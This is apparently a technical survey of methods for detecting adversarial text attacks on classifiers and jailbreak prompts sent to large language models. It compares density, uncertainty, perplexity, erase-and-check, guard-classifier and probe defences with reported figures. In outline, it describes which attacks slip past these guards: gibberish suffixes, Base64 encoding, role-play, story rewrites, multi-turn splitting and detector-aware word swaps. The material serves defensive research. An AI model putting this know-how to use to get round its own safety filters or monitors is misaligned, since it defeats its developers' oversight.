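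$$\mathrm{LID} = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

A text's local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is 1.4 when its neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 4, and 7.1 when they are at 3, 3.5 and 4. A high value means the neighbours are all about equally far away, as they would be for a text outside a cluster. The detector calculates one LID value for each of BERT's 12 layers and gives them to a simple classifier trained on clean and attacked texts.

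Liu and colleagues' other detector, MDRE, measures the distance from a text to the nearest training text with the same predicted label. It measures this distance in the representations of four language models and combines the four results. The table shows the accuracy of both detectors; guessing would score 50%.

| Attack | LID, IMDB | MDRE, IMDB | LID, MultiNLI | MDRE, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
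| Misspellings | 91.4% | 91.9% | 73.3% | 70.2% |
| Word swaps | 84.1% | 75.6% | 58.5% | 63.2% |
| Translation into another language and back | 90.9% | 95.1% | 61.5% | 68.1% |

The last row is notable because most other detectors aren't designed for paraphrases. MDRE's results on word swaps are less impressive. On IMDB, it scored lower than FGWS, the frequency-based dictionary method, which scored 79.6%.

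*Text-Defend* (Omar and Sukthankar) uses the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a text is with how isolated its neighbours are. If $A(x)$ is the average distance from text $x$ to its nearest neighbours, with very short distances rounded up, the score is the average of $A(x)/A(y)$ over each neighbour $y$. Ordinary texts score about 1. A text that is on average 6 units from its neighbours scores 3 if each neighbour is on average 2 units from its own.

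Omar and Sukthankar used the method to remove attacked texts from training data and reported F1 scores of up to 92.4%. These results are not reliable evidence, because 24 of the 27 figures they report for BERT on AG News are identical to figures that Yoo and colleagues published for a different dataset, IMDB, and different attacks. Eight of the nine figures for the local outlier factor also match those for the plain Gaussian. Omar and Sukthankar acknowledge that an attacker could create a cluster of adversarial texts, which would then be one another's neighbours.

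### Clustering texts when data are scarce

*SCAD* (2024) presents a detector for developers with little clean data. The detector assumes that clean texts form several groups, each lying close to its own flat surface, or subspace, within the 768 dimensions. To find the groups, it reconstructs each text's vector from a few others, then groups texts whose vectors help to reconstruct one another. It found six groups in SST-2, five in Yelp and eight in IMDB.

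The detector fits a Gaussian to each group, assigns an incoming text to the nearest subspace, and flags it if its density there is too low. These groups contain whole texts and only describe what is normal, whereas the Synonym Encoding Method clusters words and uses the clusters to rewrite the text.

SCAD had an F1 of 94.0% on TextFooler attacks with a tenth of the Yelp training data and 94.3% with all of it. RDE had 74.3% with a tenth and 79.2% with all of it. But a tenth of Yelp is still 56,000 reviews. The IMDB test, with 2,500 reviews, is closer to real scarcity, and SCAD's advantage there was much smaller, with an F1 of 90.4% compared with RDE's 87.4%.

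### Attacks that lie close to clean texts

Density detectors get worse when attacked texts lie close to clean ones. Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *CASN*, try to solve this by training a network to estimate the direction in which the density of clean texts rises fastest:

$$s(h) \approx \nabla_h \log p(h)$$

Here $h$ is the text's internal representation. The detector moves $h$ in this direction in many small steps, with some random noise, and measures how much $h$ changes along the way. The representations of clean texts should change less because they start in the right region.

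On SST-2, CASN detected TextFooler attacks against BERT with an F1 of 99.3%, compared with 82.9% for RDE. On AG News, it detected BAE attacks with an F1 of 99.8%, compared with 77.1% for RDE. Both tests included failed attacks, which can be nearly identical to the original texts, so the almost perfect scores are surprising. Other researchers would need to reproduce them before a defender could rely on them.

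### Far-boundary examples

Most of these tests use attacks that stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the victim model unsure of its answer. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, made the attacks continue until the victim model was confident in the wrong label. They added a condition to the usual definition of an adversarial example:

$$P\big(f(x') \mid x'\big) \geq \epsilon$$

They set $\epsilon$ to 0.9 for reviews and news, and called the results far-boundary examples. Continuing the attack did little further damage to the meaning. People rated how well the altered text preserved the original meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, and far-boundary examples averaged 3.90 on SST-2, compared with 3.96 for ordinary attacks.

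The table shows the share of TextFooler attacks on BERT that each detector caught at a 10% false positive rate, first for ordinary attacks and then for far-boundary ones.

| Detector | SST-2 | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 64.0% → 31.2% | 95.2% → 82.0% | 73.9% → 66.0% |
| RDE | 62.9% → 31.9% | 96.0% → 71.9% | 72.0% → 31.5% |
| FGWS | 62.9% → 61.8% | 83.0% → 84.8% | 67.1% → 72.2% |
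| Perplexity | 31.2% → 41.9% | 76.1% → 83.3% | 45.7% → 49.9% |
| ADDMU | 67.1% → 62.0% | 99.2% → 97.5% | 78.7% → 72.8% |

The detector in the first row flags texts when the victim model's prediction has low confidence. It did about as well as RDE on ordinary attacks, so RDE may owe much of its success to detecting uncertainty in a more complicated way. When the attacks moved further from the decision boundary, RDE caught fewer than half as many on Yelp.

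FGWS and perplexity held up better because they examine the words themselves. An attacker who wants a more confident wrong answer usually has to change more words, which leaves more evidence for these detectors.

Yin and colleagues describe RDE as worse than random guessing on far-boundary examples because its F1 fell below 50% on SST-2 and Yelp. This comparison is wrong because, at a 10% false positive rate, flagging texts at random would give an F1 of only about 17% on their balanced test sets. RDE scored about 45%, so it got much worse but still did better than chance.

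Yoo and colleagues had tried a similar attack on IMDB and found that RDE's AUC fell by only about three to six points. Part of the difference comes from the choice of measure. In Yin and colleagues' Yelp test, RDE's AUC fell by only seven points, from 89.6% to 82.7%, while the share of attacks it caught fell by 40 points.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

ADDMU, the detector in the last row of the table, relies on the idea that a victim model can give a confident but unstable answer. It measures two kinds of instability.

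Model uncertainty comes from small random changes to the victim model. ADDMU runs the text through it 10 times with dropout switched on, which means randomly disabling some of its internal units. Developers normally use dropout only during training. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability of category $i$ in run $j$, model uncertainty is the variance of this probability across the runs, averaged over the $C$ categories:

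$$\mathrm{MU} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\mathrm{Var}_j(p_{ij})$$

Data uncertainty comes from changes to the text. ADDMU makes 100 copies with between 10% and 40% of the tokens masked on average. If $y$ is the label of the full text, $x_j$ is a masked copy, and $N_d$ is the number of copies, then

$$\mathrm{DU} = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{j=1}^{N_d}\big(1-p_y(x_j)\big)$$

Suppose the victim model assigns its label a probability of 95% for the full text, but 90%, 60%, 30% and 20% for four masked copies. The average for the masked copies is 50%, so DU is 0.5, which is high for such a confident prediction.

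The detector then compares both values with those of clean texts. If 4% of clean texts have at least as much model uncertainty and 10% have at least as much data uncertainty, it multiplies the two shares to get 0.004. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine such results, gives a clean text a 2.6% chance of a product this low if the two measures are independent. They probably aren't, but ADDMU only uses the combined value to rank texts, and the defender can set the threshold on clean data.

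Data uncertainty alone caught 98.9% of ordinary TextFooler attacks on AG News, model uncertainty alone caught 82.0%, and the two combined caught 99.2%. On sentence pairs, model uncertainty caught more attacks than data uncertainty (65.1% compared with 59.6%), and the combination caught 68.9%. Far-boundary attacks on sentence pairs remained difficult to detect, and ADDMU caught only 34.9% of those made with BAE.

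Some of the attacks that ADDMU missed had changed the meaning of the text. In one of them, BAE changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen", so the classifier's new label, negative instead of positive, was correct. When people relabelled BAE's attacks on SST-2, they found that the sentiment had changed in 60% of those ADDMU missed but only 14% of those it caught. The missed texts often look like normal members of their new category because their meaning now fits it.

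ADDMU needs 110 extra runs per text, and Yin and colleagues used some attacked texts to choose its settings. An attacker could also try to reduce the model's uncertainty directly. *Attacking Bayes* (2024) found that attacks on image classifiers could almost completely defeat detectors that rely on uncertainty.

### Disagreement between models

Another way to detect an unstable prediction is to compare the predictions of several models. *TREATED* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2021) splits the victim model's embedding layer, which turns words into vectors, into several parts. Each part combines with the same later layers to form a reference model, and the reference models are trained together. The detector flags a text if the reference models predict different labels for it.

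Let $p$ be the chance that the reference models agree on a clean text, and $q$ the chance that they agree on an adversarial one. If half of all texts are adversarial, then

$$P(\text{adversarial} \mid \text{disagree}) = \frac{1-q}{2-p-q}$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $q = 0.1$, a disagreement means a 94.7% chance of an attack. If only one text in 1,000 is adversarial, the chance is less than 2%.

On IMDB, TREATED caught 96.0% of TextFooler attacks on a small convolutional network and flagged 5.2% of clean reviews. It did much worse with RoBERTa, where it caught 50% to 71% of attacks, depending on the method, and flagged 13% to 36% of clean reviews. This may be because the shared layers make up most of a large pretrained model, so the reference models probably have many of the same weaknesses.

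A separately trained model may be a better reference. Liu and colleagues gave RoBERTa the adversarial IMDB texts that BERT had misclassified, and it classified 87.1% of the word-swap attacks correctly. IMDB has only two labels, so the two models disagreed on all of these. A detector that flagged every disagreement would have been at least 87% accurate on their test, better than LID or MDRE. But RoBERTa classified only 32.2% of the back-translated texts correctly, so the detector would have missed most of those attacks.

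### Access, retraining and clean data

Density and neighbour methods usually need white-box access because they use the victim model's internal vectors. ADDMU uses only the model's outputs, but part of it relies on dropout, which a company that rents its classifier can't switch on. The company could still measure data uncertainty if the service returns probabilities, or it could compare the service's labels with those of its own second classifier.

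A detector that reads internal vectors also has to match the exact model that produces them. Retraining the victim model changes the vectors, so developers have to fit the detector again. To address this, *GraphRectify* (2026) tries to transfer a detector from one network to another.

Other recent work applies similar ideas to large language models. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (2025) found that adversarial inputs compress the overall shape of internal representations in six models. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) uses a classifier with only 288 parameters to track a signal through a model's layers. The classifier detects harmful intent, so it might not detect a synonym swap in a film review.

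Most of these methods also need clean texts that resemble those the classifier will receive. UAPAD, the detector from the previous section that adds a universal perturbation, is one exception. *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* (2023), which introduced it, shows how to compute the perturbation without the original training data. This helps when privacy rules prevent the defender from keeping that data.

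### Honest texts that look unusual

A text can be unusual without being an attack. A detector fitted to film reviews may assign a low density to an honest review of a concert recording because the training data contained nothing like it. The same can happen when a news classifier receives the first reports about a new technology. A low density shows only that the text differs from the clean examples, and the Mahalanobis method was originally meant to find both attacks and unfamiliar inputs.

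This problem may partly explain Liu and colleagues' results on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Both detectors were much less accurate there than on IMDB, and the test sentences came from different sources than the training sentences. Liu and colleagues warn that clean texts from a different distribution can reduce accuracy.

*Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) treats unfamiliar texts and attacks as separate problems. It compares both with ordinary texts at the input, at each hidden layer and in the output probabilities. A defender who can tell the two apart could discard the attacks and send the unfamiliar texts to a person.

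Refitting the detector on recent texts would help it handle new subjects, but texts from live traffic may include unnoticed attacks. RDE should tolerate a few of these, because it leaves out nearly half the texts in each category when it estimates what is normal. If a new subject is still rare, however, RDE may also leave out the legitimate texts about it.

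## Screening prompts sent to large language models

All the detectors described so far protect a classifier that chooses from a fixed set of labels. A large language model generates free text, so there may be no label whose sudden change would reveal an attack. The attacks are different too. In a jailbreak, someone words a prompt so that the model answers a request its developers trained it to refuse.

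Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that nobody reads these prompts before the model does, so attackers have little reason to hide their changes. They can add as much text as the model accepts. One widely studied attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses a model's gradients to build a string of gibberish, often 20 tokens long, and appends it to a harmful request. Because the gibberish doesn't replace any words, a synonym table has nothing to restore. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, add that the extra text can be longer than the request itself, so proofs that cover only synonym swaps don't apply.

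### Perplexity filters

Gibberish has high perplexity, meaning that it is improbable under a language model. Jain and colleagues tested two filters based on this:

1. Run a language model over the prompt and record the negative log probability of each token.
2. For the whole-prompt filter, average these values over all the tokens. For the windowed filter, average them separately over each stretch of 10 tokens.
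3. Flag the prompt if the whole-prompt average, or the average of any window, is above a threshold.

Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens with an average of 3 and a 20-token suffix with an average of 9. The average for the whole prompt is

$$\frac{180 \times 3 + 20 \times 9}{200} = 3.6$$

The whole prompt has a perplexity of about 37 with the suffix and 20 without it, and many harmless prompts score higher than 37. A window inside the suffix has a perplexity of about 8,100. Defenders need windows more as prompts get longer, because the suffix has less effect on the perplexity of the whole prompt.

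Jain and colleagues set each threshold at the highest value found in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The filters therefore ignore those requests, which the protected model should refuse anyway, and flag only text that is more unusual than any of them. Across five models, the whole-prompt filter missed at most 1% of GCG prompts and the windowed filter missed none. However, the whole-prompt filter also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged an average of 8.9%, reaching 16% with one model.

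Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, studied which harmless prompts cause these false alarms. They calculated GPT-2's perplexity for about 175,000 ordinary prompts and 1,407 attack prompts produced with GCG. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts scored above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. These ordinary prompts were mostly short and contained code, mathematics, foreign words, misspellings or unusual symbols. One-word messages such as "yes" and "continue" had no score because there was no earlier token to predict them from.

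The best single threshold, close to 1,000, had an F2 score of 87.2%. F2 is a version of F1 that gives more weight to catching attacks than to avoiding false alarms. Adding the prompt's length as a second measurement raised F2 to 94.2%, because GCG prompts are long and most of the strange harmless ones are short. This improvement depends on the length of prompts from one attack. The combined detector caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test.

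*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that perplexity varies so much between ordinary texts that any single threshold would cause many errors. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter on emails containing hidden instructions for the model. It worked extremely well on unreadable instructions but poorly on readable ones. The filter needs little extra computation because the model already calculates token probabilities. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* proposes scoring individual tokens instead of whole prompts, which can show where the strange text is. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), a perplexity filter sometimes stopped more attacks than the other guards but was the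 least accurate on harmless prompts.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested a windowed filter on jailbreaks written in fluent language, such as role-play scenarios. The perplexity score didn't cross the threshold in any of 3,000 records, although a separate rule based on token ratios blocked 803 of them. The sample is small, because the records come from only 100 prompts, each counted once for every combination of six models and five thresholds. But the jailbreaks were no less probable than ordinary prompts, so a lower threshold would have blocked ordinary prompts too.

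### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues try to remove the added text instead of measuring how strange it is. Their method, erase-and-check, needs a safety filter, which is a classifier that labels a text harmful or safe:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase some tokens and run the filter on what remains.
3. Repeat for every allowed way of erasing up to $d$ tokens.
4. Flag the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful.

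If an attacker adds at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions the filter checks is the original request. The filter therefore catches any request it would recognise without the added tokens, whatever those tokens are. A filter based on Llama 2 recognised 92% of the AdvBench requests, and a trained DistilBERT classifier recognised all 120 in its test set. These figures are also the guaranteed detection rates for attacks of up to $d$ tokens.

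The number of checks depends on where the added text may be. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, including the check on the full prompt, the counts are

$$\text{suffix: } d+1 \qquad \text{one block: } 1 + nd - \frac{d(d-1)}{2} \qquad \text{any tokens: } \sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n}{j}$$

The table shows the results for a 100-token prompt.

| Most tokens erased | From the end | One block anywhere | Any tokens |
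|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 298 | 166,751 |
| 6 | 7 | 586 | 1,271,427,896 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,811 | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

The number of ways to erase any set of tokens follows the same formula as synonym swaps with one alternative per word, because each token either stays or disappears. Checking every possibility can therefore become unmanageable even without a dictionary. Prompt length also affects the number of blocks to check. Checking every block of up to 20 tokens in a 10,000-token prompt takes 199,811 runs of the filter, while checking only suffixes of up to 20 tokens still takes 21.

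With DistilBERT as the filter, Kumar and colleagues needed about 0.3 seconds per prompt to check blocks of up to 30 tokens. Erasing any six tokens from anywhere in the prompt took 28 seconds, even though their test prompts were short. They know of no attack that scatters its tokens through a prompt, so a defender may not need the slower check yet.

Checking more versions of a prompt also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless versions, and its errors were independent, a harmless 100-token prompt would have a 2% chance of being flagged after 21 checks and an 84% chance after 1,811. Real errors aren't independent, because versions of the same prompt resemble one another. Still, Llama 2's accuracy on safe prompts fell faster when it checked blocks than when it checked suffixes. DistilBERT's accuracy stayed above 98%, probably because Kumar and colleagues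 also trained it on partly erased safe prompts.

Faster versions of the method lack the guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the prompts made by erasing tokens from the end, and it caught more than 90% of GCG attacks on the filter in under 0.03 seconds per prompt. Another repeatedly erases the token whose removal makes the prompt look most harmful. After nine rounds, it caught more than 94% in under 0.06 seconds per prompt.

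Erase-and-check didn't help against Pratap and colleagues' fluent jailbreaks. Across six models, 13.3% of the attacks succeeded without a defence and 13.2% succeeded with it, whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Its guarantee still holds but doesn't apply to these prompts, because the harmful request is spread through the whole scenario and there is no added block whose removal would expose it.

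### Trained prompt classifiers

The safety filter inside erase-and-check can also work alone. Many services run a trained classifier on each prompt, and some also check the model's answer. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared three such guards with their own system. The table shows the share of jailbreaks each caught. In the PAIR attack, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. The PAIR column gives the range over three protected models.

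| Guard | WildJailbreak collection | AIM, a public role-play template | Requests encoded in Base64 | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 43.8% | 100% | 0% | 32.5–34.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 49.2% | 55.2% | 0% | 40.0–54.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 54.0% | 49.0% | 100% | 48.7–66.9% |
| GuardrailAgent | 87.5% | 100% | 98.1% | 70.0–76.9% |

GuardrailAgent compares each prompt with a store of known jailbreaks and with summaries of published attack methods. Like a synonym dictionary, this store needs constant updating. GuardrailAgent's perfect score on AIM may reflect little more than recognition, because the store comes from widely used public collections. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) matches prompts in several languages against a fixed English list. On tests consisting mostly of well-known templates, it caught 78% to 92% of attacks with at most 1% false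 positives. Longer lists caught more attacks but produced more false positives.

*TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models and found that encoded prompts remain a weakness, although Llama Guard 4 handled Base64 without difficulty in Chang and colleagues' test. Zychlinski and Kainan count characters per token, an extra check for such prompts that needs little computation. PolyGuard-8B, one of the better models in *TRACE*, missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe ones. The guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) caught 96.2% of jailbreaks from WildJailbreak after training on a different dataset.

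Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, avoid training a classifier. They ask a language model to grade how malicious a prompt is from 0 to 9, but they read the model's probabilities for all ten digits instead of just the digit it chooses. The average grade, weighted by these probabilities, is $s^+$. A second request grades how harmless the prompt is, which gives $s^-$, and the final score is

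$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}s^+ + \tfrac{1}{2}(9 - s^-)$$

If a prompt gets 7.2 for malice and 3.0 for harmlessness, its score is 6.6. The harmlessness grade is meant to reduce false alarms on prompts that only sound dangerous.

### Reading the model's internal states

A language model computes thousands of internal values for every token it reads. A linear probe is a very small classifier that uses these values to estimate whether the text is harmful:

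$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top h_t + b)$$

Here $h_t$ contains the internal values at token $t$, $w$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), accuracy was as low as 76% for probes on early layers and reached 93% for the best probe on later layers. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), small classifiers could also separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts using hidden states and attention outputs.

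Unlike the density detectors for text classifiers, a probe learns from both harmful and harmless text, so it can accept a harmless prompt on an unfamiliar subject.

*Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) describes two other detectors, which look for particular concepts in the model's internal values. JBShield flags a prompt if these values indicate both toxic content and an attempt at manipulation, and HiddenDetect measures how similar they are to the values for refusal phrases. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), JBShield wrongly flagged only one of 1,805 harmless prompts, compared with 33 for Llama Guard, but it also missed more attacks.

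Probes need very little computation because the protected model has already produced the internal values they use. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations. Their system at the AI company Anthropic screens exchanges for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It runs a probe on all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier.

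In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges on for further checking, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, far below the 10% false positive rate common in tests on word swaps. The first version of the system, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Cunningham and colleagues use the 0.38 figure for comparison, but their rebuilt version of the old system refused only 0.073%. The reduction in computation is clearer, since the new system adds 3.5% as much computation as the rebuilt one.

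Long prompts cause the same problem for probes as for perplexity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table compares a probe that averages its score over the whole prompt, one that uses the highest-scoring window of 10 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a judge.

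| Error | Average probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
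| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Averaging over a whole prompt can hide a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Averaging over shorter windows largely solves this. Using a probe for clear cases and Gemini for the roughly 8% of prompts the probe was uncertain about gave a lower overall error than either alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Gemini for everything. However, the margins of error were wide.

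### Harmful requests in ordinary language

Some signals used to defend classifiers also apply to gibberish suffixes. The suffixes are improbable, like badly fitting synonyms, and fragile. Pratap and colleagues cite earlier tests of SmoothLLM, which makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and takes a vote on the model's answers. In those tests, changing 10% of the characters cut GCG's success rate to below 1%.

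A fluent harmful request contains no altered word to find, and rewording it leaves the request intact. The average success rate of Pratap and colleagues' fluent jailbreaks rose from 13.3% to 15.2% with SmoothLLM and to 16.0% with a vote over paraphrases. Masking 30% of the tokens and having the model refill them lowered the average to 10.7%, but the rate fell from 56% to 28% for one model and rose from 24% to 36% for another. The other four models had refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so the averages depend almost entirely on these two.

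Internal states remain useful because they carry information about meaning, but probes that read them can still miss many attacks. The windowed probe missed 42.5% of the attacks rewritten as stories, compared with 8.6% of short, direct ones. Attackers can also split a request over several turns so that each message looks harmless. In Pratap and colleagues' tests, a monitor that scored the conversation after every turn raised an alarm in 12% of successful attacks and 15% of the other conversations.

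A defender can get more evidence by looking at the answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced separate checks on prompts and answers with one classifier that reads both. Testers then found 0.009 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts instead of 0.019, though the lower rate is based on only two vulnerabilities. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* has small models write draft answers, which a guard checks before the main model responds. On average, this reduced the rate of missed attacks by about 30% compared with checking the prompt alone.

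A defender who reads the answer must still decide which requests are harmful. A student, a security engineer and a criminal may all ask, in the same words, how attackers exploited a known software flaw. Kramár and colleagues had security experts label such prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14% of the harmless ones.

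## Accuracy, speed and attackers who know the detector

Researchers who build detectors for text classifiers often choose their own attacks and test texts, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. Yoo and colleagues released a shared benchmark in 2022, partly so that others wouldn't have to generate their own attacks. Making 5,000 attacked IMDB reviews with TF-adj, the strict version of TextFooler, can take 44 hours.

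The benchmark applies four word-level attacks (TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj) to classifiers for IMDB, AG News, Yelp and SST-2. To build a test set, Yoo and colleagues split the original texts into two groups. In one group, they attacked every text that the classifier labelled correctly and kept the altered texts that fooled it. They took a roughly equal number of clean texts from the other group.

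Zhu and colleagues used this benchmark to compare RTD-Guard with six other detectors, with BERT as the victim model. The table shows each detector's AUC averaged over the four attacks, its lowest AUC in the 12 tests, and the time it took to check 2,444 AG News texts.

| Detector | AG News | IMDB | Yelp | Lowest of 12 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTD-Guard | 98.0% | 97.7% | 98.6% | 96.5% | 35.3 s |
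| Gaussian density | 91.8% | 94.0% | 65.9% | 65.1% | 40.6 s |
| Robust Density Estimation (RDE) | 95.9% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 94.4% | 63.9 s |
| Frequency-guided substitution (FGWS) | 79.9% | 81.9% | 82.8% | 70.3% | 78.3 s |
| Perplexity | 76.9% | 69.5% | 70.2% | 62.7% | 123.1 s |
| GradMask | 95.1% | 95.7% | 97.7% | 93.7% | 168.3 s |
| Word-level Differential Reaction (WDR) | 96.6% | 95.9% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 384.1 s |

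RTD-Guard had the highest AUC in 11 of the 12 tests. The exception was TF-adj on IMDB, where RDE scored 98.0%, WDR 96.8% and RTD-Guard 96.5%.

FGWS is the only detector in the table that uses a dictionary, and its average doesn't show how much its performance varied between attacks. Its AUC was about 91% on PWWS, which uses WordNet, but only about 71% on BAE, which doesn't. At a 10% false positive rate, FGWS caught 91.0% of PWWS attacks on AG News, slightly more than GradMask (90.9%) and RDE (89.7%), which both need access to the classifier's internals.

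The four best detectors have similar scores, and their order may not be reliable. For TF-adj attacks on AG News, Zhu and colleagues report an AUC of 95.4% for RDE, but Yoo and colleagues report 97.5%, the same as RTD-Guard's score. The two teams also report different figures for perplexity on the same attacks, 65.9% and 73.3%. Perplexity doesn't depend on the victim model, so the teams must have used different texts or different language models.

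Changing the victim model can matter much more. The plain Gaussian method did badly on Yelp when the classifier was BERT. Yoo and colleagues found the same, with an AUC of 66.5% for TextFooler attacks. When the classifier was RoBERTa, the AUC was 96.3%.

*RedHerring Attack* independently compares FGWS and WDR on PWWS attacks, and its results are much better for FGWS, the dictionary method. WDR was two to four points more accurate on AG News, while FGWS was slightly ahead on IMDB with all three classifiers. On the short Rotten Tomatoes reviews, FGWS scored 82% to 84% and WDR scored 55.5% to 77.1%; guessing would score 50%. PWWS is the attack that suits FGWS best, so these results don't show that FGWS is better in general.

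### What the running times measure

FGWS, which uses a dictionary, was faster than perplexity, GradMask and WDR, so avoiding a dictionary doesn't necessarily make a detector fast. RTD-Guard was the fastest, but its inventors measured the speeds. The speeds also depend on how efficiently each program was written, and some of the slower methods could probably run much faster.

The victim model alone took 8.9 seconds to process the 2,444 texts. WDR took about 43 times as long, as expected, since it runs the classifier once per word and the median AG News text has 44 words. GradMask needs two ordinary runs and a backward pass, and a backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a run. The total should therefore be roughly 36 seconds, but Zhu and colleagues measured 168.3 seconds.

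The Gaussian method needs only one run of the classifier. Calculating the distance then takes about 590,000 multiplications per category, which is negligible next to the billions that BERT needs. An efficient version should take little more than nine seconds, about a quarter of RTD-Guard's time. RDE adds only a little arithmetic compared with running BERT. Yet RDE took 23.3 seconds longer than the plain Gaussian, close to the 25 seconds that Yoo and colleagues report for fitting it, so the timing may include work that a defender does only once.

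FGWS also seems slower than necessary. Its two classifier runs take 17.8 seconds, which leaves about 25 milliseconds per text for replacing rare words. Looking up a few dozen words in a table should take far less than that.

RTD-Guard takes four times as long as the victim model alone, although Zhu and colleagues describe its time as "only marginally above" the victim model's. The two classifier runs take half of that time and ELECTRA takes the other half. A graphics card that classifies 275 news texts per second could handle about 69 with RTD-Guard and six with WDR. The difference between the two detectors would be larger for film reviews, because WDR needs more runs for longer texts.

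### Attackers who know the detector

In all these tests, the attacker tried to fool only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can test each possible word swap against both and keep only swaps that help change the label without triggering the detector.

Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on FGWS and on their own method, Randomized Substitution and Vote. They gave five attacks access to both the detector and the classifier, a small word-based network for AG News. The table shows how often the system produced the right label after the detector corrected the texts it flagged. "Unaware" attacks targeted only the classifier, and "aware" attacks also targeted the detector.

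| Attack | No detector | FGWS, unaware | FGWS, aware | Random voting, unaware | Random voting, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 43.6% | 76.2% | 48.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| PWWS | 37.1% | 75.8% | 45.4% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| PSO | 36.4% | 76.2% | 42.7% | 86.8% | 84.8% |
| TextFooler | 24.8% or 34.8% | 77.5% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| HLA | 41.9% | 80.0% | 50.9% | 88.1% | 89.4% |

Wang and colleagues give two figures for TextFooler without a detector, 24.8% and 34.8%. The second is probably a misprint, because only 24.8% is consistent with the 36.8% average they report for the five attacks.

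FGWS lost most of its benefit, probably because an attacker can avoid it by choosing common words. Random voting lost almost nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacker can't easily tell which swaps are working, because the same text can get different answers.

For HLA, accuracy was higher when the attacker knew about the detector, even though such an attacker could have reused the texts from the unaware attack. This suggests that the aware attacks weren't as strong as they could have been, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Still, an attacker could test each swap several times and average the answers, which would remove much of the randomness. Wang and colleagues don't report trying this, so random voting may be less robust than the table suggests.

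Both detectors in this test use synonym dictionaries. Wang and colleagues left out DISP, which doesn't use one, because running its extra models during the attacks would have taken too much computation.

Few adaptive tests of dictionary-free detectors exist. In one, Yoo and colleagues tested RDE against an attacker that continued until the classifier was at least 90% confident in the wrong label. RDE's AUC fell by a few points, while FGWS and perplexity did better than before. On PWWS attacks against RoBERTa, RDE fell to 92.0% and FGWS reached 95.3%. Yoo and colleagues then fine-tuned the classifier on 80 previously detected attacks, which raised RDE's score to 94.5%.

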